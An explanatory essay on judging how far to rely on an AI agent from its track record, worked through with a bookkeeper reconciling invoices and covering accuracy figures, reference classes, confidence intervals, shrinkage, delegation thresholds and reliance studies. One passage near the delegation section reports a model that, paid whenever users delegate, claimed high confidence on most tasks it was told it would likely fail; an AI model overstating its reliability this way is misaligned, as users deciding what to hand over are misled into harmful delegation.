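# Using an AI agent's track record to decide how far to rely on it

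## What a track record is and how it differs from an explanation of one case

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps, such as opening files, running calculations and entering data into other software, and uses each result to decide what to do next. The agent's track record is a summary of how it performed over many past tasks. People choose surgeons and suppliers partly on such summaries, and developers, testing firms and sellers now publish them for agents. A user can also get an explanation of a single output, such as a display of similar past cases. Most experiments on how people use either kind of information have involved systems that predict or advise and leave the final decision to a person. Research on agents that act on the user's behalf is newer.

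How much a track record helps depends on the decision the user has to make. For example, a bookkeeper at a small building firm may be deciding whether to let an agent reconcile the firm's invoices, which means matching each supplier's invoice to an expense in the firm's books. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents that does this work, lists several complications: a supplier appears under several names, the firm pays one invoice in parts across two periods, or the invoice date differs from the payment date. A missing invoice number makes duplicates impossible to detect, and a wrong date puts the expense in the wrong month. Such errors can pass through the later steps without triggering an alert, so the bookkeeper may not notice them.

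### Four kinds of record

The simplest thing she could learn is the agent's accuracy, but she has to distinguish between two figures. Stated accuracy is the success rate someone tells her, which the developer has usually measured on test data before anyone used the system. Observed accuracy is the success rate she, or whoever monitors the agent, sees once it is in use.

Accuracy figures are often given without the details needed to interpret them. A product list in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) credits an invoice agent with "90%+ capture accuracy" without specifying the kind of invoices or what counted as a correct capture. Capture means only reading the invoice. The same list has a separate agent for reconciliation, with no figure, and a hurried buyer could easily assume the 90% applies to both.

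*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) provides a fuller record. It tests models on 160 accounting tasks set in ten invented companies. Accounting experts wrote the tasks, 61 of which are reconciliations, and listed criteria for each. Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, met 56.4% of the criteria on average, which does not mean that it reconciled 56.4% of the accounts. In one practice task, another model met 11 of the 24 criteria but missed the main error the experts had built into the task. The company had booked $23,500 of lawyers' fees as an expense when they should have been an asset. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right in all eight attempts. The bookkeeper therefore needs to know what the testers counted as success before she can use any of these percentages.

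She also needs to know the case mix, the proportions of easy and hard tasks in the record. Benchek and colleagues kept tasks on which three leading models had scored badly, so an agent might do better on her routine invoices than on the test, though it might also do worse. *FinBalance* (2026), another test of reconciliation, gives models clean text from documents that its makers composed, and they accept that it does not measure how well a system in production reads documents. Clean text differs from a delivery note photographed on a muddy building site. Observed accuracy covers such photographs, but only if somebody checks the agent's work closely enough to find its mistakes.

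A second kind of record covers only invoices like hers. Similar-input accuracy is the agent's success rate on the past inputs that most resemble the current one. For example, the agent might have been right on 41 of the 50 past invoices closest to this one. Somebody has to decide what "closest" means. Statisticians call the set of past cases from which a rate is taken a reference class, and there is usually more than one plausible choice.

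Peer comparison sets the agent's record beside those of other agents, human practitioners or the user herself on the same kind of task. Ramp, which sells an accounting agent named Stack, claims that Stack outperformed every general-purpose model in a test of more than 200 tasks that working accountants built and graded. Even if the claim is accurate, the best of several agents may still fail too often for the user's purposes. The ranking also doesn't compare Stack with the user, which is the comparison she needs if she would otherwise keep doing the invoices herself.

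Agents with similar scores can also fail in different ways, which may matter to a bookkeeper. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), where agents had to find and report one figure from scanned records of the US Treasury, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%. Argon often ran out of time but was usually right when it answered, while Opus answered quickly and misread more figures. An unfinished invoice is a nuisance to her, but a wrong digit in the ledger may go unnoticed until an audit, so she might reasonably prefer Argon despite its lower score.

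The last kind is a group breakdown, which reports the record separately for different kinds of people, tasks or settings. Its groups are fixed in advance, whereas similar-input accuracy gathers a new set of cases around each new input. Benchek and colleagues break their results down by type of task, and this changes the order of the models. GLM-5.2 ranks above Grok 4.5 overall, but on reconciliation Grok 4.5 met 47.4% of the criteria and GLM-5.2 met 44.1%. With only 61 reconciliation tasks, a gap of that size may well be due to chance. Still, someone who wants a model only for reconciliation has no reason to base her choice on the other 99 tasks. She would most like a breakdown by type of firm, with building companies listed separately, but each group would then contain few tasks, because each invented company in the test supplies only 16.

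### The single invoice

Suppose she has let the agent start, and it proposes to book a timber merchant's invoice under "materials". Beside the proposal, it shows three past invoices from the same merchant, all of which the firm booked under "materials". This is a case-based explanation, which explains one output by showing particular past cases that resemble it. Intuit's QuickBooks bookkeeping software already does something close to this. According to Intuit's help page *How AI suggestions help match and categorize bank transactions*, it suggests the category the user normally chooses for a supplier and shows a snapshot of the user's history with that supplier. If the user has no similar transactions, QuickBooks can draw on how other businesses classified theirs, as Intuit's *Learn about updates to the new AI-powered banking page* explains.

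The software may also attach a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely this output is to be correct. *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, describes accounting software that gives such a score for a transaction's classification. QuickBooks uses confidence as a cut-off. It fills in a category when one stands out as the most likely, and otherwise, according to Intuit, it offers the user several to "consider".

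*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) distinguishes a model's accuracy from its confidence, which are easy to confuse because both can be given as percentages. Accuracy summarises a whole set of predictions and gives little insight into whether any one of them is correct. Confidence applies to a single prediction, but it is only the model's estimate, and raw scores are often poorly calibrated, so the share of correct outputs among those marked 90% may be much lower or higher than 90%. Interpreting a confidence score therefore requires a track record, which someone has to build by collecting the outputs given that score and counting how many were correct.

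A case-based explanation differs even more from a track record, because it contains no outcomes of the agent's work. A track record shows how many past tasks the agent attempted and how many it got right. The three timber invoices show how the firm booked similar items, and they would look the same beside a proposal from an agent that gets half its invoices wrong. They support the answer "materials", but they don't show how good the agent is.

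A track record and an explanation of one case therefore help with different decisions. The bookkeeper consults the record when she is deciding whether to use the agent for invoices at all, often before it has processed any of hers. She looks at the three past invoices when she has to accept or change a particular proposal. A good record doesn't settle that decision, since even an agent that is right 95% of the time will sometimes propose nonsense. She also can't decide whether to buy the agent from three relevant invoices alone.

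They also leave her with different work. With a record, she asks whether the agent succeeds often enough to make handing over the work worthwhile (the break-even chance is her delegation threshold), and whether her invoices are enough like the tested ones for its success rate to carry over. She can do most of this without looking at any particular invoice. With the case-based explanation, she has to judge a resemblance, which requires knowledge of bookkeeping. The new timber invoice might be for a storage shed that the firm will keep for twenty years, which makes the shed an asset. The three precedents would then resemble the invoice in supplier, amount and wording but differ in the one respect that matters. An experienced bookkeeper would probably catch this, but a new assistant might not.

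Similar-input accuracy lies between the two. Like the case-based explanation, it selects past cases that resemble the present one, but the bookkeeper sees only the accuracy rate for those cases, 41 out of 50. She doesn't have to make fifty comparisons, but she has to accept someone else's measure of similarity. If that measure is based on supplier and layout, the shed invoice is grouped with the plank invoices and the rate for planks is applied to it. The advantage of similar-input accuracy over a confidence score, which also applies to a single output, is that it is based on counted outcomes.

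### Relying on a system and trusting it

This information helps if people who have it rely on the system more appropriately. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right, or better than the user, and not following it when it is wrong or worse. Over-reliance means users follow the system when they should not, and under-reliance means they reject it when they should follow it.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found little agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance. A common approach looks only at final answers and counts a person as over-relying if they end with the system's wrong answer. But if the bookkeeper had already settled on "materials" before the agent proposed it, we can't tell from her acceptance whether the agent influenced her. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that nobody can infer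 reliance from such cases. Many experiments therefore have people answer first, then see the system's answer, then decide. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer. On its own, it does not distinguish good switches from bad ones, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that appropriate reliance requires both following helpful advice and declining unhelpful advice.

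There is a further difficulty in the words "where it is right", because the user finds that out afterwards, if ever. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, partly meet it by defining appropriate reliance through a comparison: follow the system in situations where it is more accurate than people are. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, go further and drop hindsight altogether. They define a person's reliance level as a conditional probability,

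γ = Pr(she chooses the AI's answer | the AI's answer differs from her own),

and call the level appropriate if it is that of an ideally rational person who has the same information and maximises her expected payoff.

Suppose the bookkeeper and the agent disagree about 100 invoices, exactly one of the two is right about each invoice, and each correct booking is worth one point.

| Kind of invoice | Disagreements | Agent right | Bookkeeper right |
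|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in one sum | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Paid in instalments | 40 | 14 | 26 |
| All | 100 | 65 | 35 |

If she knows only the overall record, she does best by following the agent every time, which earns 65 points. If she knows the breakdown, she does best by following the agent on the invoices paid in one sum and keeping her own answer on the rest, which earns 51 + 26 = 77 points. Her reliance level is then 60%. She still accepts nine wrong answers and rejects fourteen right ones. Someone counting these with hindsight would find both over-reliance and under-reliance, although she did as well as her information allowed.

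If she instead follows the agent on 60 invoices picked without regard to their kind, her reliance level is still the ideal 60%, but she can expect only 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 35 = 53 points. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall discrimination loss, because it comes from failing to distinguish the cases in which the agent is better from those in which she is. They call it reliance loss when she follows the agent too often or too seldom overall, as she does if she follows it every time and scores 65 points instead of 77. They suggest that an accuracy figure can correct a mistaken belief about how often the system is right, and that explanations or better incentives may help people who hold the correct belief but choose badly between the system's answer and their own. The table makes that distinction a little less clear, because a group breakdown, which is a kind of track record, lets her discriminate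 here.

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it also depends on the person's workload, her confidence in her own ability, and whether she has time to engage the system and the effort is worth it. Short of time on the last day of the month, the bookkeeper may accept everything the agent proposes while thinking poorly of it. Or she may give it six out of seven on a trust questionnaire and still redo every invoice because her employer insists. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. A questionnaire also tends to collect one rating for the whole system, which cannot show whether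 she followed it on the right invoices. A track record that raises people's reported trust may therefore improve their reliance, worsen it, or leave it unchanged.

All of these measures assume that the AI only gives advice. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis describe, the person receives a recommendation and makes the final decision. An agent that reconciles invoices may instead act on its own. Intuit groups some transactions for the user to review and post with one click, but its agent posts others by itself, such as payments that arrive through a link on the invoice. Ramp lets the user choose where the agent runs alone and where it stops for her. When an agent posts an invoice by itself, the bookkeeper has formed no answer of her own, so researchers can't count disagreements or see whether she changes her answer. Her reliance consists of which invoices she hands over and how many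 she checks afterwards. A case-based explanation can help her only with the invoices she opens, so she has to go by the agent's track record for the rest.

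## What a success rate over many tasks implies for the next task

Suppose the agent has booked 1,000 of the building firm's invoices and got 900 right. If the next invoice were a random draw from the same pile and the bookkeeper knew nothing else about it, the agent would have a 90% chance of getting it right. But she can see that it comes from a subcontractor and mixes labour with materials. The agent has got only 28 of 40 such invoices right, or 70%.

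An overall success rate can average over very different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give each task its own chance of success, since an agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The overall rate is the average of those chances, weighted by how often the agent meets each task. In their example, an agent meets one task three-quarters of the time and succeeds at it with probability 0.2, and meets another a quarter of the time and succeeds with probability 0.8. Its overall rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is 15 percentage points above its chance on the first task and 45 below its chance on the second.

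The bookkeeper's 90% could likewise come from an agent that has a 90% chance of success on every invoice, or from one that always succeeds on nine kinds of invoice and always fails on a tenth. With the second agent, she could handle the tenth kind herself. Sorting invoices by kind wouldn't help with the first agent, because its risk of failure is the same on every invoice.

### One invoice, several success rates

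The subcontractor's invoice also arrived as a photograph, so it belongs to a second class, in which the agent got 57 of 60 invoices right, or 95%. She can't choose between the two classes by taking the narrower one, because neither contains the other, and only two past invoices belong to both.

This is the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define it in just these terms: a case falls into two classes, neither inside the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. They quote a puzzle about a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Going by that, the chance that Alfred, who attended, didn't pay is 99%. But Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and 9 of the 10 scouts there paid, which makes it 10%. He is also Canadian, and 2 of the 3 Canadians paid, which makes it 33%. Nobody else at the rodeo was both,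 so the class that fits him best has no other members to count. (Anyone with the full counts can in fact work out that he paid, since nine scouts and two Canadians would otherwise make eleven payers. Someone with only the three percentages can't, which is a small argument for publishing counts.)

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main accounts of probability all have their own versions of this problem, including the view that a probability is a frequency and the view that it is a person's degree of belief. A bookkeeper who calls 80% "just my own estimate" still has to decide how much weight to give each of the agent's success rates.

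*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the problem isn't really a problem, because different prediction methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, and one can choose a method that is calibrated on the sets one cares about. The bookkeeper would then choose a way of estimating the agent's chance of success that is calibrated on subcontractors' invoices, if those are the ones where mistakes matter.

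No imperfect method is calibrated on every set, though. Hu (2024) points out in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that for any such method, one can define a group containing exactly the cases it got wrong, and the method is miscalibrated on that group. Hu is writing about risk scores for people, and she objects that writers on fairness move from a group's rate to a claim about one person without arguing that the group is the relevant one. A group defined by the method's errors is contrived, and nobody could pick it out in advance, so the reply still works in practice. But Hu's point means the user has to justify the choice of sets. If the agent tends to confuse labour with materials, that is a decent reason to group items that come from subcontractors. Arriving on a Tuesday is not a good reason to group items, whatever the Tuesday rate is.

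Roth and Tolbert think the problem becomes milder when someone makes many predictions at once. Suppose one model estimates the agent's chances from the type of supplier and another from the format of the document, and their estimates differ substantially on thousands of invoices. Those invoices form a reference class, so checking how often the agent succeeded on them can show that at least one model is wrong there and allow it to be corrected. Two models therefore can't remain equally well supported while their estimates differ substantially on a large share of cases. A software company with a million processed invoices could use this method. It is much less useful to a firm with 40 invoices of the relevant kind, and it doesn't solve the problem for an individual invoice.

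### Narrower classes and wider intervals

No past invoice is identical to the new one, so the bookkeeper has to count some that differ. The fewer differences she allows, the fewer invoices she can count, and the number falls quickly. For example, in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024), 2,689 of the 5,000 diabetes patients are women, 620 are women over 80, and only 6 are Hispanic women over 80.

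A confidence interval shows what this costs. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, produces ranges containing the true rate about 95% of the time. The textbook version for an observed rate p in n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The Wilson interval is a little more complicated:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If an agent succeeded at 900 of 1,000 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 88% to 92%. If it succeeded at 28 of 40 tasks in a narrower class, the interval runs from about 55% to 82%. Using the narrower class lowers the estimate from 90% to 70% and makes the interval about seven times as wide.

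The choice of formula matters most for a short perfect record. If the agent has got 5 out of 5 invoices right, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, but five successes can't show that the agent never fails. The lower end of the Wilson interval is 57%. With no failures in n tasks, that lower end is n/(n + 3.84), so the agent needs 9 straight successes to get it above 70% and 35 to get it above 90%.

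*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that on a tool-use test of only 20 questions, some textbook intervals shrink to zero width or extend beyond 100%. In the paper's simulations, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that larger samples don't reliably fix the problem. When the true rate is 0.5%, as it might be for a rare failure, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but 79.2% of the time with 592. For samples of 40 or fewer, the paper recommends the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval.

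Even the Wilson interval assumes that the 40 invoices are independent pieces of evidence. If they all came from four subcontractors, each with its own layout, the bookkeeper has something closer to four pieces of evidence than 40. Developers' tests raise a similar issue when they repeat every task. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of a measured rate as

(τ² + average of ρ(1 − ρ)/N) / M,

where M is the number of tasks, N the number of runs per task, ρ the chance of success on a task and τ² the variance of ρ between tasks. Take tasks that vary as in their example and run 40 of them ten times each. The standard error, a usual measure of how far an estimate tends to be off, is then 4.6 percentage points. Anyone who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would report 2.4. More runs reduce only the part of the error that comes from the agent's inconsistency, and, as they note, no number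 of runs can correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Borrowing from the rest of the record

The bookkeeper doesn't have to choose between counting all 1,000 invoices equally and discarding 960 of them. She can give each past invoice a weight according to how much it resembles the new one:

estimated chance = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where yᵢ is 1 if the agent got invoice i right and 0 if it did not, and wᵢ is larger the closer invoice i is to the present one. This is the general form of similar-input accuracy. With equal weights it gives the overall rate of 90%. If the 40 subcontractors' invoices have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, it gives 70%. Small weights can matter a good deal, because there are so many dissimilar invoices. At a weight of just 0.05 each, the other 960 pull the estimate up to 81%.

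Statisticians reach much the same place by shrinkage, which moves the rate for a small group part of the way towards the overall rate. The usual formula adds m imaginary cases on which the agent performs at its overall rate. With m = 20, the estimate for the subcontractor's invoice is

(28 + 20 × 0.9) / (40 + 20) = 46/60 ≈ 77%.

Adding the imaginary cases is the same as giving each of the 1,000 invoices a weight of 0.02 and each of the 40 similar ones an extra 1. The imaginary cases count for less as real ones accumulate. With 280 successes in 400 similar invoices, the estimate would be 71%, close to the observed 70%, while a record of 5 in 5 would come down from 100% to 92%. This fits the intuition in *SureMap* (2024), a method for estimating AI performance by group, that groups with more samples need less shrinking.

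Mixing in cases known to be different can improve an estimate because the expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Shrinking adds some bias, but it can reduce the variance by more than it increases the squared bias, as Herlihy and colleagues explain. If the agent's true rate on subcontractors' invoices is 80%, shrinking lowers the typical error with 40 cases from 6.3 percentage points to 5.4. But if the true rate really is 70%, shrinking raises the typical error from 7.2 points to 8.2, because these invoices are too unlike the rest for it to help.

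In the standard model, called beta-binomial, adding 20 imaginary cases assumes that the agent's true success rates on different kinds of invoice have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points around 90%. Someone who thought 15 points more realistic would add only 3 imaginary cases and get an estimate of 71%. One can estimate this standard deviation from the kinds of invoice already on record. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes this sort of model for benchmarks in which some tasks have very few questions.

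The other extreme is to apply the overall result to everybody, and research on drug trials illustrates the risk. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulates a drug that works in most patients but has no effect in one subgroup. Using the overall effect for that subgroup gave 95% intervals that contained the true effect in only 15% of runs. Intervals from a separate estimate for the subgroup contained it in 95% of runs, and those from a simple form of shrinkage did so in 93%, with a modest bias towards the effect in the other patients. Shrinkage also identified the subgroup as the worst one in 63% of runs, compared with 51% for separate estimates. That would help a user looking for the tasks that an agent does badly, although shrinkage still failed to identify the worst subgroup in 37% of runs.

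There is some evidence that agents' past results on related tasks carry over to new ones. *HSPR* (2026) estimates a new agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, by running it on only some of them. It groups tasks by how earlier agents did on them, and uses each new result to inform the estimate for the rest of the group. In the full set, 41.3% of tasks were ones that no earlier agent used for comparison had solved, and new agents solved only 1.84% of those. Grouping tasks by other agents' results rather than by their wording is sensible, but it works only for tasks that other agents have already attempted, which excludes new work such as an invoice that arrived this morning. The method also helps less on the smaller, checked version of SWE-bench, where the 500 tasks form 426 groups, so most tasks have no others to share results with.

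### When handing over the task pays

Whether 77% is good enough depends on what success and failure are worth. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model a user who can either do a task herself, and be sure of succeeding, or pay an agent that may fail. Let r be the value of the completed task, e the cost of her own effort and c the agent's fee. If she does the task herself, she gains r − e. If she delegates it to an agent that succeeds with probability p, her expected gain is pr − c. Delegating has the higher expected gain when p exceeds 1 − (e − c)/r.

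Their formula treats a failed task as merely worthless, but a wrongly booked invoice can also do damage. If a failure costs her a further h, delegating is worth pr − (1 − p)h − c, and she should delegate if

p > (r − e + c + h) / (r + h).

The right-hand side also equals 1 − (e − c)/(r + h). The fraction is the highest failure rate she can accept, calculated by dividing the effort she saves, net of the fee, by everything she loses when the agent fails. With r = 100, e = 40 and c = 10, she saves 30 per invoice. If failure does no further harm (h = 0), she loses 100 per failure and can accept failure on 30% of invoices, so her delegation threshold is 70%. If h = 200, she loses 300 per failure and the threshold is 90%.

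The table applies this to the three estimates. Each entry is her expected gain from delegating, compared with the 60 she gets by doing the invoice herself.

| Estimate of the agent's chance | Gain if h = 0 | Gain if h = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate, 90% | +20 | 0 |
| Rate on similar invoices, 70% | 0 | −60 |
| Similar invoices after shrinkage, 77% | +7 | −40 |

The choice of reference class matters a great deal when failure is costly, but it hardly affects the decision when failure is harmless, because then none of the estimates gives a reason not to delegate. If she uses the overall rate, she will conclude that it makes no difference whether she or the agent does the subcontractor's invoice, but on the shrunken estimate she loses 40 on average each time she delegates one.

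For a single decision with these payoffs, only her best estimate of p counts, so a 77% chance is worth the same to her however wide the interval around it. The width matters when she can learn more before committing herself, because an interval of 55% to 82% includes values on both sides of the 70% threshold. But in Arghal and colleagues' model, users see how the agent did only when they delegate. If she stops giving it subcontractors' invoices, its record will stay at 28 in 40 even if it improves. She could let it process a few more while also doing them herself, though she would pay for both.

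Relaxing two of the assumptions changes the threshold. First, she isn't infallible. If her own chance of success is q, the threshold falls to q − (e − c)/(r + h), which is 85% at q = 95% and h = 200. Second, she may be able to check the agent's work. If a check costs v and catches every error, and she then redoes the failed invoices herself, delegation is worthwhile when p exceeds (c + v)/e. The harm h drops out because no error gets through. A check costing 10 would put the threshold at 50%, and the agent's success rate is well above that even on subcontractors' invoices. This result depends on the check catching every error, which a cheap check of invoices often won't do.

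If she instead asks the agent how likely it is to succeed, its answer may be misleading. Arghal and colleagues told a language model its true chance of success and placed it in the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

### Comparing agents that did different work

An overall rate depends on the tasks as well as on the agent, so a comparison of two overall rates can point the wrong way. Here is an invented case in which agent B is better than agent A at both easy and hard tasks:

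| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 855 of 900 (95%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 90.5% |
| Agent B | 196 of 200 (98%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 67.6% |

A's overall rate is nearly 23 points higher, entirely because A did mostly easy work. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen innocently, for instance when customers give their hardest tasks to the agent they think is best, or because an agent or its seller picks tasks that will make the agent look good.

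The user can correct for this by applying each agent's success rates on easy and hard cases to their own mix of cases. If 70% of the bookkeeper's invoices are easy, she can expect a success rate of 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 = 81.5% from A and 86.6% from B. B does better on any mix because it is better on both kinds of invoice. More often, each agent will be better at some kinds of task, and the right choice will depend on the mix. Milletarì and Kundu cite Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks on which some models led the overall ranking but none was consistently ahead across business settings.

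This remedy still depends on the choice of reference class. Somebody decided which tasks count as hard, and a further split, say by document length, could reverse the comparison again. A split is more useful if it is based on something that plausibly causes failures and if each part contains enough tasks for a meaningful success rate.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose that 50 of the firm's 1,000 invoices are duplicates. An agent that approves everything is 95% accurate but stops none of them. Another agent stops 45 of the duplicates but also delays 95 genuine invoices, so it is only 90% accurate. If paying a duplicate costs 300 and an unnecessary delay costs 10, the more accurate agent's mistakes cost 15,000 and the other's cost 2,450.

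She needs the false negative rate, the share of cases requiring action in which the system took none. It is 100% for the first agent and 10% for the second. Herlihy and colleagues report this rate separately in assessing a system that refers patients for extra care after they leave hospital, because the patients who suffer are those it wrongly passes over. Splitting the record by kind of error makes the samples smaller, just as splitting by kind of task does. The second agent caught 45 of 50 duplicates, which gives a Wilson interval of about 79% to 96%, so its true miss rate may be as high as one in five.

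When an agent starts work for a particular user and only the mix of tasks changes, its new success rate must lie between its worst and best rates on the separate kinds of task. For agent A, that range is 50% to 95%, so its 90.5% test rate is a weak guide to the new rate. The effect of new kinds of task is harder to bound, and a high rate can always fall much further than it can rise. Suppose a fifth of the bookkeeper's invoices are unlike anything in the test and the agent keeps its 90% rate on the others. Its overall rate would be 72% if it failed on all the new ones and 92% if it succeeded on all of them.

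These bounds also assume that the agent stays the same. Milletarì and Kundu define success chances for a fixed configuration, meaning the model, the software that runs it, and the tools and data it works with. If the developer replaces the model, or the firm connects the agent to a different ledger, the old count comes from a different system, and how much of it still applies is a matter of judgement.

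### Following too often and following the wrong answers

Knowing the right rate is only useful if the user acts on it well. Guo and colleagues use a common scale to measure reliance loss and discrimination loss, both introduced earlier. The bottom of the scale is the baseline, the score of the better of two crude policies, always following the AI or never following it. The top is the benchmark, the score of an ideally rational person who looks at each case and chooses between the AI's answer and her own. The distance between them is the most a person could gain by choosing case by case.

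In the bookkeeper's 100 disagreements with the agent, always following it earned 65 points and following it only on invoices paid in one sum earned 77, so the distance is 12. Suppose she follows it on 80 invoices, 50 of the 60 paid in one sum and 30 of the 40 paid in instalments. She can expect 61 points. A rational person who also had to follow the agent 80 times would do so on all 60 invoices paid in one sum and 20 of those paid in instalments, and could expect 71. The bookkeeper loses 77 − 71 = 6 points by following too often, a reliance loss of 6/12 = 0.5. She loses another 71 − 61 = 10 points by following on the wrong invoices, a discrimination loss of 10/12 = 0.83. If she corrected only how often she follows the agent, the larger loss would remain.

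An overall success rate bears directly only on the 6 points. It is the same for every invoice, so it gives her no reason to trust the agent's answer on one invoice more than its answer on another. She may have her own reasons to distinguish between them. For example, she could rank the invoices by how unsure she is of her own answer and follow the agent on the ones near the top. The agent's overall rate then determines how far down the list she should follow it, but not the order of the list.

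A user deciding whether to defer to an agent when they disagree needs the agent's success rate in those cases, which can be far below its overall rate. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the user and the agent are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the agent is right only half the time. If the user is instead right 80% of the time, the agent is right in 69% of their disagreements. A user who always defers because the agent is "90% accurate" may be relying on it too much.

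Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in which an AI gave advice and a person made the decision. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to follow the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and none of the explanations reduced that loss significantly. A more accurate belief about the AI's overall success rate would hardly have improved their performance.

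Lai and Tan's experiment on telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones fits the argument less well. People who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw heatmaps, which highlight the words behind a prediction, but a lower discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was likely to do better than they would. That's possible, since a figure may prompt people to use their own doubts more sensibly, but the result would look the same if the heatmaps had led people to rely on the AI for the wrong reviews. Guo and colleagues also warn that a measure aimed at one loss will probably affect the other in practice. The claim that an overall rate can reduce only reliance loss is therefore about the information in the rate, and showing people the rate may still affect both losses.

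The hotel experiment was also unusual because the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten what they actually did in every condition. Choosing ideally case by case would have added only a little. When a system is better than the user almost everywhere, she needs little more than its overall success rate and her own. The overall rate is least useful when the two are about equally good, as in the admission test, because always following the system then has little advantage over never following it, and the results depend on choosing the right cases in which to follow it.

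In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it from the start. The two losses can therefore move in opposite directions, which a study reporting only final accuracy would not show. The sizes of all these losses are less certain. Most cases in such experiments are unique, so the main analysis takes the observed outcome as the truth about each case. This gives the ideal person some hindsight and makes the discrimination loss look larger. A more conservative calculation, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

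A record can reduce discrimination loss only if it varies with the task, as group breakdowns and similar-input accuracy do. Researchers have tested similar-input accuracy on users, but the possible gain is easy to calculate for an agent that acts alone. If each failure on the 1,000 invoices does a harm of 200 and the observed rates are the true ones, delegating all the invoices is worth 60,000 to the bookkeeper, the same as doing them all herself. The overall rate of 90% therefore gives her no reason to prefer either. If she keeps the 40 subcontractors' invoices and delegates the other 960, on which the agent is right 90.8% of the time, the total is 62,400.

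## Experiments that tell people an accuracy figure

The calculations so far assume a bookkeeper who knows the agent's success rate and acts on it sensibly. Real users may ignore the figure, misread it, or stop believing it once they have watched the system for a while. Researchers test how the figure affects users by giving people different accuracy figures for the same predictions, so any difference in how people use the predictions must come from the figure. In every experiment described here, the system only predicts or advises, and a person makes the final decision.

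### Speed dating with a model's advice

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments with almost 3,800 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read descriptions of forty real speed dates. Each description gave one dater's age and field of study, what they valued in a partner, and how they had rated the date. For each date, the participant guessed whether the dater wanted to see the other person again, then saw a machine learning model's prediction and could change the guess.

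Participants read in one sentence of the instructions that the researchers had tested the model on a large set of speed daters and what percentage it had got right. They saw a reminder with every prediction. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see a figure of 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or no figure. The figures were all true, because the researchers had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 other speed daters, and all four gave the same answers on the forty dates in the experiment.

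Yin and colleagues used two measures of how often people followed the model. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer. Suppose a participant agrees with the model from the start on 12 of 20 dates and switches to its answer on 2 of the other 8. Her agreement fraction is 14/20, or 70%, but her switch fraction is 2/8, or 25%. The switch fraction is the better measure of the model's influence because it leaves out the 12 answers that already matched.

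Over the first twenty dates, the 1,994 participants followed the model more if they had been told a higher accuracy figure. The figure accounted for 3.6% of the variation between participants in the agreement fraction and 6.1% in the switch fraction (η²). People who were told 90% or 95% followed the model more than the rest, while people who were told 60% or 70% behaved much like those who were given no figure.

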